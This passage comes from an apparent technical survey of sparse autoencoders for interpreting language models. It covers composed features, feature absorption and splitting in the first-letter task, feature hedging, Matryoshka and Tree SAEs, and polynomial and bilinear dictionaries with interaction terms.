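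In their first dataset, every input contained one concept from each group, always at equal strength. The SAEs mostly learned directions close to the diagonals, which represent pairs of concepts. Of the five SAEs they trained at one setting, only one found any of the original directions. A commenter objected that the data consist only of points on the diagonals, so the diagonals describe them better than the axes do. Anders agreed that the SAE was not really learning composed features there.

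In the second, more informative dataset, the two strengths varied independently, so the activations filled a square, and the SAEs found the diagonals even more cleanly. The L1 penalty accounts for this. For strengths a and b, the penalty is a + b with the original directions and √2 times the larger strength with the diagonals. When a and b are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these penalties average 1 and about 0.94, so the diagonals have a slightly lower penalty even though they usually need two active features as well. Adding a term for closeness between decoder directions, as Till had proposed, did not help, because the four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four original directions.

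In a third dataset, 75% of the inputs contained only one concept. A lone concept of strength a adds a to the penalty if the dictionary uses the original directions, but √2a if it uses the diagonals. The average penalty is now lower for the original directions, at about 0.63 compared with 0.77 for the diagonals. Yet the SAEs found the original directions only some of the time, with no clear dependence on the learning rate or λ. These failures seem to come from training rather than from the loss. Till had noticed something similar in the first dataset, where few SAEs came close to the best solution for their objective, and suspected that such small models get stuck in local minima. Anders reported preliminary signs that larger dictionaries got stuck less often.

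An example with two dimensions and four concepts is much simpler than a language model, and Anders later doubted that two sets of mutually exclusive concepts were the best way to study the question. Two groups of n concepts form n² pairs but contain only 2n concepts, so each pair quickly becomes rare as n grows. The researchers therefore expected SAEs to recover the separate concepts when n is large. Two concepts that nearly always occur together could be an exception.

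### Which dictionary matches the network

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* concludes more generally from the coloured shapes that the activations at one layer cannot show whether the network uses colours and shapes or whole objects. A researcher could design an SAE that favours separate colours and shapes, but only by knowing in advance that this is the right structure. In a real layer, that structure would also be hidden among an unknown number of other features.

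One commenter objected that the example is too easy, because the activations split neatly into a colour part and a shape part, and a good method could detect the split without looking at later layers. The Apollo researchers replied that the split could exist without the network using it, but agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which is why the title includes "may be". Another commenter pointed out that the same choice would arise for a transcoder if both its input and its output split into colour and shape, and likewise for a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several layers. The researchers agreed, but they see these methods as progress because they use more of the network's structure.

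A different objection was that the choice may not matter much. If a later layer uses "blue", it will have two connections, one from "blue square" and one from "blue circle". Someone who knows that both features involve blue can add the connections up, and is still far better off than someone looking at raw neurons. The researchers answered that the same defence applies to the neurons, which contain all of the information and can also be added up in the right way. The task is to find that way. How much this matters depends on what the dictionary is for. Two connections are easy to add up, but ten shapes would produce ten and further properties would produce hundreds, and anyone who wants to remove "blue" by ablation has to find them all.

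The network may also use both descriptions at once. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq imagined a language model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space, where the dimensions are attributes such as size and furriness and each animal is a particular combination of their values. Some circuits in this model read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read "furry" to determine whether someone with allergies is at risk.

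The activation equals a sum over animals and also a sum over attributes, so adding the two sums gives twice the activation. Halving every strength corrects the total, but a circuit that reads only "elephant" then wrongly appears to get half its input from the elephant feature and half from the fifty attributes. A circuit that reads "size" has a thousand small connections if we use only animals, while the elephant circuit has fifty if we use only attributes. Sparsity favours the animals because one feature of strength 1 replaces fifty attributes whose strengths, if equal, add up to √50, or about 7.

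Critics replied that such a model has no real concept of an elephant, because it could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. On their view, the attributes are the basic units and the animals are just common combinations. Bushnaq answered that the model can still represent a tiny elephant as "elephant" plus "tiny", with interference of around 1/√50, or 0.14, and that a description in attributes alone would make the elephant circuit very hard to recognise. Another reply was that a language model handles many tasks, so an SAE may not have room for 1,000 animals and may learn the fifty attributes instead. The example proves that a network's useful directions need not fit into one dictionary, but Bushnaq's belief that this is common in real models is a guess.

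### Combinations in trained dictionaries

SAEs trained on language models contain both composed features and groups of features that work together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for these groups in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They then removed links between low-scoring pairs until no cluster had more than 200 features.

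Most features were isolated, but some formed clusters with a clear meaning. One cluster in Gemma-2-2B had features for "one of", "some of" and "all of". Text that activated both "some of" and "all of" ranged from "many of" to "almost all of", depending on which feature was stronger. In GPT-2 Small, one feature encoded the day of the week and another encoded whether the token included a space. Other clusters seemed to reflect ambiguity. For example, features for different senses of "how" were active together when the sense was unclear.

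Clusters became smaller and fewer in wider SAEs, as expected if extra room allows more specific features. Individual pairs of features also coincided less often, partly because the number of active features levelled off at about 30 per token in GPT-2 Small, which makes any given pair less likely to coincide in a wider dictionary.

Meta-SAEs break composed features back into parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The second dictionary has to be small for this to work. A meta-SAE with 100 features could just copy 100 directions for coloured shapes, but one with 20 features can describe each direction exactly as one of ten colours plus one of ten shapes.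 Like the first SAE, a meta-SAE relies on geometry, so it can't show that later layers use the parts.

Two-word phrases provide a larger test of whether dictionaries give combinations their own features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, took 1,500 such phrases from web text and selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. They then checked whether the text that activated each selected unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases when the unit was a transcoder feature and for close to 0% when it was a neuron. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. The neurons still detected the phrases very well, with an average AUC of 0.988 (the chance of ranking a text with the phrase above one without it), so a high detection score is poor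 evidence that a unit is dedicated to a combination.

Other results from the same work give some reason to doubt that these phrase features correspond to units of the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders repeatedly on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, roughly 94% of the features that closely matched a single neuron had a counterpart in another training run, against about 9% of the other features. Most phrase features are presumably in the second group, since so few neurons are dedicated to phrases. If so, which combinations get their own feature may depend a good deal on random variation between training runs.

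### Combinations missing from the training data

A composed dictionary can fail to represent two familiar concepts the first time they occur together. Suppose an SAE has seen blue squares, blue circles and red squares, and has learned one feature for each with the encoder described above. A red circle shares its shape with the blue circle and its colour with the red square, which brings both of those features exactly to zero. It shares neither with the blue square. No feature is active, so the whole activation ends up in the reconstruction error. Separate features for colours and shapes would reconstruct the activation perfectly.

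*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on new combinations of concepts in artificial data. Each activation held a few concepts in superposition. A classifier used the SAE's feature strengths to predict whether the first concept was stronger than 0.5. The first concept occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the second half during testing.

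They compared SAEs with FISTA, an older algorithm that works out the feature strengths separately for each input. An SAE's encoder computes the strengths in a single step, whereas FISTA repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error, shrinking them towards zero each time, until it has nearly minimised the error plus the L1 penalty. When FISTA was given the true concept directions, it led to about 97% accuracy on the new combinations for every number of concepts from 50 to 10,000, so the information was recoverable. SAE features gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations.

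To find the cause, the researchers kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This made no meaningful difference, so they concluded that the dictionary was the problem. The learned directions generally had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, and no choice of strengths can make up for that. When they learned a dictionary with FISTA instead, accuracy on new combinations reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, against 83% for the linear probe. With 5,000 concepts, this dictionary was also poor, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25 to the true directions.

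In the abstract published in the UAI proceedings in August 2026, Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead blame the encoder and report that FISTA helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. The October version is more reliable because it describes the replacement experiment in detail, but the answer may depend on the SAE. With 100 concepts, a TopK SAE learned directions with an average cosine of 0.93 to the true ones, but only about half of the features it activated were the right ones, so its encoder looks like the weaker part.

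It is also unclear how far composed features are responsible, since a learned direction can be wrong in many other ways. Tests on real text have not yet settled this, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. On eight ordinary text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured average accuracies of 95.8% for the FISTA dictionary, 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a probe on the raw activations. These differences are much smaller than those on the artificial data, but the tasks did not require the dictionaries to handle combinations absent from their training data.

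## Features with exceptions: splitting and absorption

Blue and square can each occur without the other, but in many pairs of concepts one implies the other. Every comma is a punctuation mark, and the word "short" starts with S. The general concept is the parent and the specific one is the child. A child never occurs without its parent, so one of the four cases needed to calculate γ is missing. Without that case, the data cannot separate the child's own contribution to an activation from an interaction with its parent.

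Training often produces splitting or absorption instead of a dictionary with one feature each for the parent and the child, both active whenever the child is present. In splitting, several narrower features replace the general one as the dictionary grows, so "algebra" and "geometry" features might take the place of a "mathematics" feature. In absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate in some cases, where a more specific feature represents its content instead. Splitting does little harm if the narrower features are easy to find and together cover the concept. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still appears to cover the whole concept.

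### The first-letter task

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named absorption and introduced a way to measure it. They studied first letters, where the right answer is known for every token. Their prompts gave a few examples and ended with a phrase such as "dog has the first letter:", to which the language model Gemma-2-2B should answer D. They trained a logistic regression probe for each letter on the activations at tokens such as "dog". They then ran the same activations through SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

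One method for finding a letter's main feature picks the feature whose encoder row has the highest cosine similarity to the letter's probe. Usually one or two features had clearly higher similarity than the rest. A second method, k-sparse probing, trains a probe with an L1 penalty on all the features, keeps the k features with the largest weights, and trains a new probe on those alone. With k = 1, it gave similar results to the cosine method.

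Larger values of k reveal splitting. The researchers scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (how often a positive answer is right) with recall (the share of true cases it catches). If adding a feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split. In one SAE, for example, the letter L had a feature for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L", and a probe using both did clearly better than a probe using one.

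No SAE's main features detected first letters as well as the probes did. The features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0.

### The missing "short"

Feature 6510 in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S and had an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it was active on most S words but not on "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active on that token instead.

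Feature 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But feature 1085 activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

To check whether the model used that contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated features one at a time and measured the logit (the model's raw score) for the correct letter minus the average logit for the other letters. Ablating feature 1085 had a far larger effect than ablating any other. After they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, ablating what was left had no significant effect. So on this token, the model's first-letter answer depended on the component of the "short" feature that lies along the probe's direction.

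### Why silence lowers the loss

Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. The activation is u for other S words and u + v for "short". Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss by considering a family of SAEs with one parent feature and one child feature. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

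| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent feature | u − δv | u |
| Child feature | v | v + δu |

On other S words, the parent feature has strength 1 and the child feature has strength 0, so the reconstruction is u. On "short", the parent feature has strength (u − δv)·(u + v) = 1 − δ and the child feature has strength 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

which is exact for every δ. The child feature adds back exactly what the parent feature leaves out.

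The L1 penalty does depend on δ. The strengths on "short" add up to 2 − δ. If the parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%, the average total strength is

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ) = 0.30 − 0.05δ

This falls steadily as δ rises, so the lowest loss is at δ = 1, where the parent feature is silent on "short".

The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as δ rises, which lowers the penalty for free. If every decoder direction must have length one, the child feature's strength on "short" becomes √(1 + δ²), but the conclusion still holds:

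| δ | Parent feature's strength on "short" | Average total strength | Same, with directions of length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

At δ = 1, the child feature is a composed feature along u + v, like those in the previous section. Only complete absorption helps meet a limit on L0, because both features are active on "short" at any δ below 1.

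The proof does not show that training will find this solution, but in a toy experiment it did. The researchers trained an SAE with four features on four perpendicular concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second concept could occur only with the first, the SAE learned the δ = 1 solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified SAE recovers independent concepts when they are so rare that two almost never occur together. A hierarchy can't meet that condition, because a child concept always occurs with its parent.

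Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied, the child feature alone could no longer supply the right amount of the parent concept, so the parent feature supplied the rest. With both concepts at strength 1, the parent feature had a strength of 0.22, and when the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the parent feature was inactive. Absorption can also occur when the child sometimes appears without its parent. When this happened 5% of the time, the parent feature's strength was 1.00 when only the parent was present and 0.67 when both were.

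### Counting absorbed cases

To measure absorption in a real SAE, Chanin and colleagues first use k-sparse probing to find all the features among which a letter is split. They then collect the tokens on which every one of these features is silent but the ordinary probe is correct. For each such token, they estimate the effect of ablating each active feature. They count the token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect meets two conditions:

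- its cosine with the probe is above 0.025
- its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next feature.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly as having that letter.

Every SAE in the study showed some absorption, including those the researchers trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, with no clear pattern across layers. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity can therefore reduce absorption but is unlikely to remove it.

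The true absorption rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the score leaves out tokens on which the main feature is weakly active (partial absorption) and tokens on which several features share its content. The researchers also chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the final token, so ablating features at the original word has little effect.

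Low recall is a poor substitute for the absorption rate. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two across 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. The absorption rate correlated at only 0.15 with how often the main feature failed to activate for its letter, but at 0.95 with how often it failed and another feature activated in its place.

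### What the label leaves out

Feature 6510 means "starts with S, except where another feature covers it", rather than just "starts with S", and the exceptions depend on which other features the dictionary contains. People usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly, which can't reveal the cases where it fails to activate.

Absorption matters most when someone needs to catch every case. A feature that seems to track deceptive behaviour might not activate on particular kinds of deception that have their own features. Absorption also complicates ablation. Ablating feature 6510 changes nothing on "short", because its strength there is already zero. Ablating feature 1085 does remove the first letter, but it also removes whatever else the feature represents about the word. Removing only "starts with S" would require finding every absorbing feature and subtracting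 only its component along u.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It puts its features in a fixed order and trains several nested dictionaries at once, for example the first 128 features, the first 512, and so on up to the full set. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features, and the total loss is the sum of their losses.

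In the example above, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent feature and the outer one contains both. On "short", the inner dictionary reconstructs (1 − δ)u, so its squared error is 1 + δ². Raising δ from 0 to 1 now adds 1 to the error and reduces the sparsity penalties by only 2λ. Within this family of SAEs, the best value of δ falls from 1 to λ, which is usually small.

In a toy hierarchy, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE's parent feature did not activate when a child feature was present, and that a Matryoshka SAE avoided this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises results on Gemma-2-2B from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. In these tests, Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs, with competitive reconstruction.

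### Feature hedging

The inner dictionaries are narrow, which causes another problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary is too narrow to give two correlated concepts separate features, it mixes some of one concept into the feature for the other.

Suppose a dictionary has room for one feature, and the parent (direction u) occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with its child (direction v) in 10%. If the feature points exactly along u, it misses v in 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.10. If it tilts towards v, with a v component about 30% as large as its u component, the average error falls to about 0.07. The tilted feature is slightly wrong when the parent occurs alone, but much closer when both are present. Raising the sparsity penalty does not remove the tilt, because the child never occurs without the parent, so adding some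 of v does not make the feature active more often. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature picks up a negative amount of the second one.

Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, and absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. Narrower dictionaries have more hedging and less absorption.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE and trained it further, alongside a copy without the additions. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose some of what the new features represent. Absorption would change the parent's encoder row but leave its decoder direction unchanged. They tested widths from 128 to 65,536 and found hedging in every SAE, with much more at 4,096 features and below. In one case, they added a single feature, which responded to HTML links to style sheets. The old feature that lost the most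 was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

A Matryoshka SAE's inner dictionaries are narrow, so they hedge. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts some, so the two can partly cancel. *Feature Hedging* tries to balance them by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one inner dictionary, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect features. On Gemma-2-2B, with five nested dictionaries, it worked well to give each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, which left the smallest with about 32% of the full dictionary's weight. This improved results on splitting and sparse probing over both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption stayed low. It also improved results on one test of removing a chosen concept, but another test meant to measure the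 same thing favoured larger weights, and the researchers could not explain why. *Feature Hedging* also shows that a single weight cannot always cancel both effects for every feature.

### Matching pursuit and trees

Another approach changes the encoder. Earlier research on language models had suggested that the directions of parent and child concepts tend to be perpendicular, while concepts at the same level of a hierarchy may overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) calls this conditional orthogonality and builds an SAE around matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks features one at a time. At each step, the encoder picks the feature whose direction best matches the unexplained part of the activation, subtracts its contribution, and continues with the remainder. The remainder is always perpendicular to the direction just subtracted, so a child feature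 can describe what its parent has left unexplained.

In a test on 20 artificial concepts, three of which had three children each, ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE preserved the hierarchy but introduced spurious negative correlations between siblings. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered the structure both between and within levels, though it too got worse when siblings overlapped heavily. On four vision models, it also reconstructed activations better than other SAEs at the same sparsity.

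These results did not carry over to language. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on GPT-2 small and found that matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but significantly more absorption and splitting than even a plain TopK SAE. This may be because nothing in the algorithm rules out absorption. If the dictionary contains a feature along u + v, that feature matches "short" better than u or v does, so the encoder picks it first and finishes in one step.

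Cao and colleagues' own design builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each feature below the top level has an assigned parent and can be active only when that parent is active, so a child can't replace its parent. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must also reconstruct the activation on their own. During training, the algorithm periodically moves features that are never active to parents that need more children.

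They also show that a child and its parent can be unrelated even if the child is active only when the parent is. One feature for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", had an apparent child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was active on those words too, but only weakly. So they also require both features' decoder directions to align with the direction of a probe trained to detect the child.

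With about 24,000 features and an L0 between 32 and 80, Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and slightly worse on composition. They reconstructed activations better and contained substantially more parent-child pairs that met both conditions. With about 6,000 features, they had less absorption and splitting than Matryoshka SAEs. Training took under three hours on one A100 graphics processor. Cao and colleagues report, among other limitations, that many features are never active and some pairs still fail the second condition. The absorption score may also understate absorption in Tree SAEs, because it counts only cases where the parent is inactive, and a parent that is forced to be active can still be active too weakly.

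### When one feature can match a concept

All these remedies assume that a dictionary could in principle have a feature active on exactly the cases a person would call "starts with S". Zhang and colleagues work out when this is possible by treating a concept as a set of activations and asking whether a feature is active on that set and nowhere else in the data.

A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept's activations from all the others. This means the convex hull of the concept's activations (the set of all their weighted averages) must not touch the convex hull of the other activations. The condition is weaker if several features can represent the concept together, with the concept counted as present when all of them are active. The concept's hull then only has to contain none of the other activations.

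In the coloured-shapes example, a single feature, like a linear probe, cannot match "blue square or red circle", because the convex hulls of the matching and non-matching shapes cross at their midpoints. Two features can match it together if one is active when the blue coordinate minus the square coordinate is above −0.5, and the other when the square coordinate minus the blue coordinate is above −0.5. Both are then active only for the blue square and the red circle.

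A parent and child pass the stricter test. The three possible activations, 0, u and u + v, form a triangle, and a straight line can separate any corner of a triangle from the other two. A single feature could therefore match "starts with S" perfectly in this example, but the sparsity penalty leads training to a different solution. In a TopK SAE, even a feature with a suitable boundary may not activate, because it also has to be among the k strongest. Zhang and colleagues found that absorption usually happened this way in the TopK SAEs they studied. The parent feature's score was positive, but too many other features scored higher.

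They also checked how often features match first letters, using 168,964 tokens. For each letter, they considered the features active on at least 70% of its tokens and took the one active on the fewest tokens overall. This feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases across the 36 SAEs. Most of the selected features were too broad. The feature for B, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and many features seemed to represent something like "this letter near the start".

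The same data only partly fit the explanation of absorption as a child feature taking over from its parent. In one TopK SAE, the main feature for S missed 682 tokens, and 306 of them activated a feature for the fragment "st", which also responded to "estanding". Nearly all the absorbing features also responded to tokens that did not start with the relevant letter, and these made up about half of their tokens. Many represented a word and its translations. Absorption in real SAEs therefore often happens between features that overlap without one implying the other. The δ proof does not cover this case, but the toy experiment with an imperfect implication suggests that the same pressure applies.

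A higher L0 reduces absorption but makes features less specific. As L0 increased across these SAEs, the probability that the parent feature was active when the child was active rose from 0.41 to 0.91 to 0.99. By then, the parent feature also responded to unrelated tokens.

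## Dictionaries with explicit interaction terms

The dictionaries described so far reconstruct an activation only by summing features. Several researchers have added product terms, so that a combination can contribute something its parts do not contribute separately. Their designs differ in what they multiply, and there is still little evidence that the products correspond to anything the network uses.

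### PolySAE's decoder

In their polynomial sparse autoencoder (PolySAE), Koromilas and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged, so each feature still responds to one direction in the activation. The decoder gains terms for pairs and triples of features:

x̂ = b′ + Σ zᵢdᵢ + μ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼpᵢⱼ + μ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖtᵢⱼₖ

The decoder adds the vector pᵢⱼ when features i and j are both active, in proportion to the product of their strengths. It adds tᵢⱼₖ in the same way when features i, j and k are all active. The model also learns the numbers μ₂ and μ₃, and if both are zero, it is an ordinary SAE.

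Storing a separate vector for every pair of features would take far too many parameters. The PolySAE for GPT-2 Small has 16,384 features, which form about 134 million pairs. Each vector has 768 entries, so the pairs would need about 103 billion parameters, several hundred times as many as GPT-2 Small has. Most pairs would also occur too rarely for training to learn their vectors.

PolySAE instead computes the products in a small shared space:

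1. Each feature has a list of coordinates uᵢ. The decoder adds up these lists, weighted by the features' strengths, to get a single list s = Σ zᵢuᵢ.
2. One matrix turns s into the ordinary linear part of the reconstruction.
3. The decoder squares each of the first 64 entries of s, and a second matrix turns the squares into the pair part.
4. It cubes the same 64 entries, and a third matrix turns the cubes into the triple part.

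Squaring produces the pairs because the square of a sum contains the product of every pair of terms. If cᵣ is the output vector for the square of entry r, then pᵢⱼ = Σ uᵢᵣuⱼᵣcᵣ. All 134 million pair vectors are therefore weighted sums of the same 64 vectors. Even a pair that never occurred in training has a vector, which depends on the weights each feature acquired in training on other pairs.

This factorisation adds about 690,000 parameters to an SAE with 25 million, an increase of about 3%. Training on GPT-2 Small took 108 minutes instead of 90.

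### What ablating one feature removes

Suppose a dictionary has just two features, "star" and "coffee", with strengths z₁ and z₂. Let their coordinates be (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The two entries of s are then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, and half the difference between their squares is

½[(z₁ + z₂)²/2 − (z₁ − z₂)²/2] = z₁z₂

Give the first square the output vector w/2 and the second −w/2, and set μ₂ = 1 and μ₃ = 0. Leaving out the constant b′, the reconstruction is

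x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₁z₂w

Ablating "star" by setting z₁ to zero removes z₁(d₁ + z₂w), which depends on how active "coffee" is. If d₁, d₂ and w are perpendicular and have length one, and "star" has strength 2, the coordinates along them are:

| Strength of "coffee" | Reconstruction | After ablating "star" | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
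| 3 | (2, 3, 6) | (0, 3, 0) | (2, 0, 6) |

The usual ablation subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the activation, so it would remove only (2, 0, 0) in every row. The activation would keep the vector for the combination but lose the vector for one of its parts. Anyone ablating a feature in a PolySAE therefore has to specify whether to remove the product terms too.

In the general case, again without the triples, ablating feature i removes

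zᵢdᵢ + μ₂zᵢ²pᵢᵢ + 2μ₂zᵢ Σ zⱼpᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over the other active features, and the 2 appears because the decoder counts each pair in both orders. The middle term involves only feature i. The example was built so that this term cancels, but normally it doesn't, so a feature's contribution changes direction as the feature gets stronger even when nothing else is active. Some of the benefit of a quadratic decoder could come from this bending of single features and have nothing to do with interactions.

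### How well PolySAE performs

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and ordinary SAEs on four language models, with 64 active features and three sparsity methods: TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They tested how well the single best feature classified text in six tasks, such as identifying the language of a speech or the topic of a news story. The average F1 was about 8 percentage points higher for PolySAEs than for ordinary SAEs.

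The advantage varies considerably between models. The table averages F1 over the tasks and sparsity methods. The last column adds the average improvement each kind of dictionary got from using five features instead of one.

| Model | SAE | PolySAE | Advantage, one feature | Advantage, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
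| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

When the classifier uses one feature, the advantage shrinks as the models get larger, and on Gemma-2-2B it almost disappears once the classifier can use five. Some scores on that model fell sharply. With BatchTopK, for example, F1 for Amazon review sentiment dropped from 71.1 to 56.4. The benefit is much steadier on the two Pythia models.

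These classifiers take only the feature strengths as input, not the products, so any benefit from the interaction terms is indirect. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the products absorb variation due to context, which leaves each feature with a cleaner meaning. That may be right, but their decoder also differs from an ordinary one in how it parameterises and trains the linear part. Isolating the effect of the products would require training the same decoder with μ₂ and μ₃ fixed at zero, and they do not report this comparison.

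The reconstruction results are not evidence that interaction terms help. PolySAE had higher error than the ordinary SAE in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal error in two and lower error in three, and most of the differences were small. Since a PolySAE can reproduce any ordinary SAE exactly, its lowest possible error cannot be higher, so the worse results must come from training. Raising the number of squared and cubed entries above 64 did not help, and some larger settings raised the error on GPT-2 Small from 0.55 to as much as 0.79. Koromilas and colleagues infer that interactions occupy few dimensions, but difficulty in training the larger versions would produce the same pattern.

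They also tested whether the interaction terms merely track which features occur together. Across pairs drawn from the 10,000 most active features, the size of the pair vector had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the pair was active on the same token. An ordinary SAE has no pair vectors, so they used the covariance of the two features' strengths instead and got 0.82. That high correlation is unsurprising, because covariance and co-occurrence both summarise the same activations. The correlation of 0.06 does rule out that pair vectors merely record how often features occur together, but it is weaker evidence that they represent meaningful combinations, since randomly chosen vectors would also have a correlation near zero.

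To check whether the feature pairs were meaningful, Koromilas and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini score about 70,000 of them, and 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9 out of 1. Many of the published examples are easy to understand. For example, features for "administration" and the ending "-ers" are both active on "Administrators", and features for "genetic" and "mod" are both active on "genetically-modified". But GPT-4o-mini saw only each feature's typical tokens and some sentences in which both features were active, and it scored how well the sentences matched the combined concept. The prompt didn't include what the pair vector adds to the reconstruction, so two ordinary SAE features for "Canada" and "oil" could get a high score on a sentence about a Canadian pipeline without any interaction term.

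The steering test has a similar gap. For 27 combined concepts, with 12 prompts each, the researchers added the sum of two features' decoder directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, to GPT-2 Small's activations. When they combined "Canada" and "oil" in a prompt about a controversial cross-border project, the model produced "Keystone XL" with PolySAE's directions and "Trans Mountain pipeline" with an ordinary SAE's. PolySAE's sums were also closer to directions computed from sentences with and without each concept, with an average cosine of 0.37 against 0.31. PolySAE did better on 11 concepts, worse on 2 and the same on 14.

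Some of the changes listed as successes are less convincing. "Dragon" and "steel" were supposed to produce "Iron", as in the Iron Horde of a video game, but the steered model wrote "Grim Reaper". More importantly, dᵢ + dⱼ is the additive part of the decoder. If adding it is enough to produce the combined concept, the test is evidence for PolySAE's individual directions but does not show whether the pair vectors have any effect on the model.

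### Multiplying directions in the activation

PolySAE multiplies features after the encoder has found them. A bilinear autoencoder multiplies earlier, within the encoder itself. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, give each feature two directions, l and r, and define its strength as

z = (l·x)(r·x)

On the four coloured shapes, a feature whose l points along blue and whose r points along square has strength 1 for the blue square and 0 for the other three objects. If l and r both equal u_blue − v_square, the strength is 1 for the blue circle and the red square, and 0 for the other two. So a single quadratic feature can compute the XOR of blue and square, which no ordinary SAE feature can.

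The decoder doesn't reconstruct x. It reconstructs the grid of products of every two coordinates of x, written x ⊗ x, as a weighted sum of the features' own grids l ⊗ r. A model with 1,024 coordinates has a grid of about a million entries, but training never has to build it. The squared error expands into

Σ zᵢzⱼ(lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ) − 2 Σ zᵢ² + |x|⁴

which needs only the feature strengths, the inner products between their directions, and the length of x.

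This design assumes that concepts correspond to simple patterns in the grid, which is a different claim from PolySAE's. In the coloured-shapes example, the activations are purely additive (γ = 0), yet the blue-times-square entry of the grid is 1 only for the blue square. A bilinear feature can therefore represent a combination even if the network added nothing for it. The products show which directions are present together in an activation, but not whether those directions interact.

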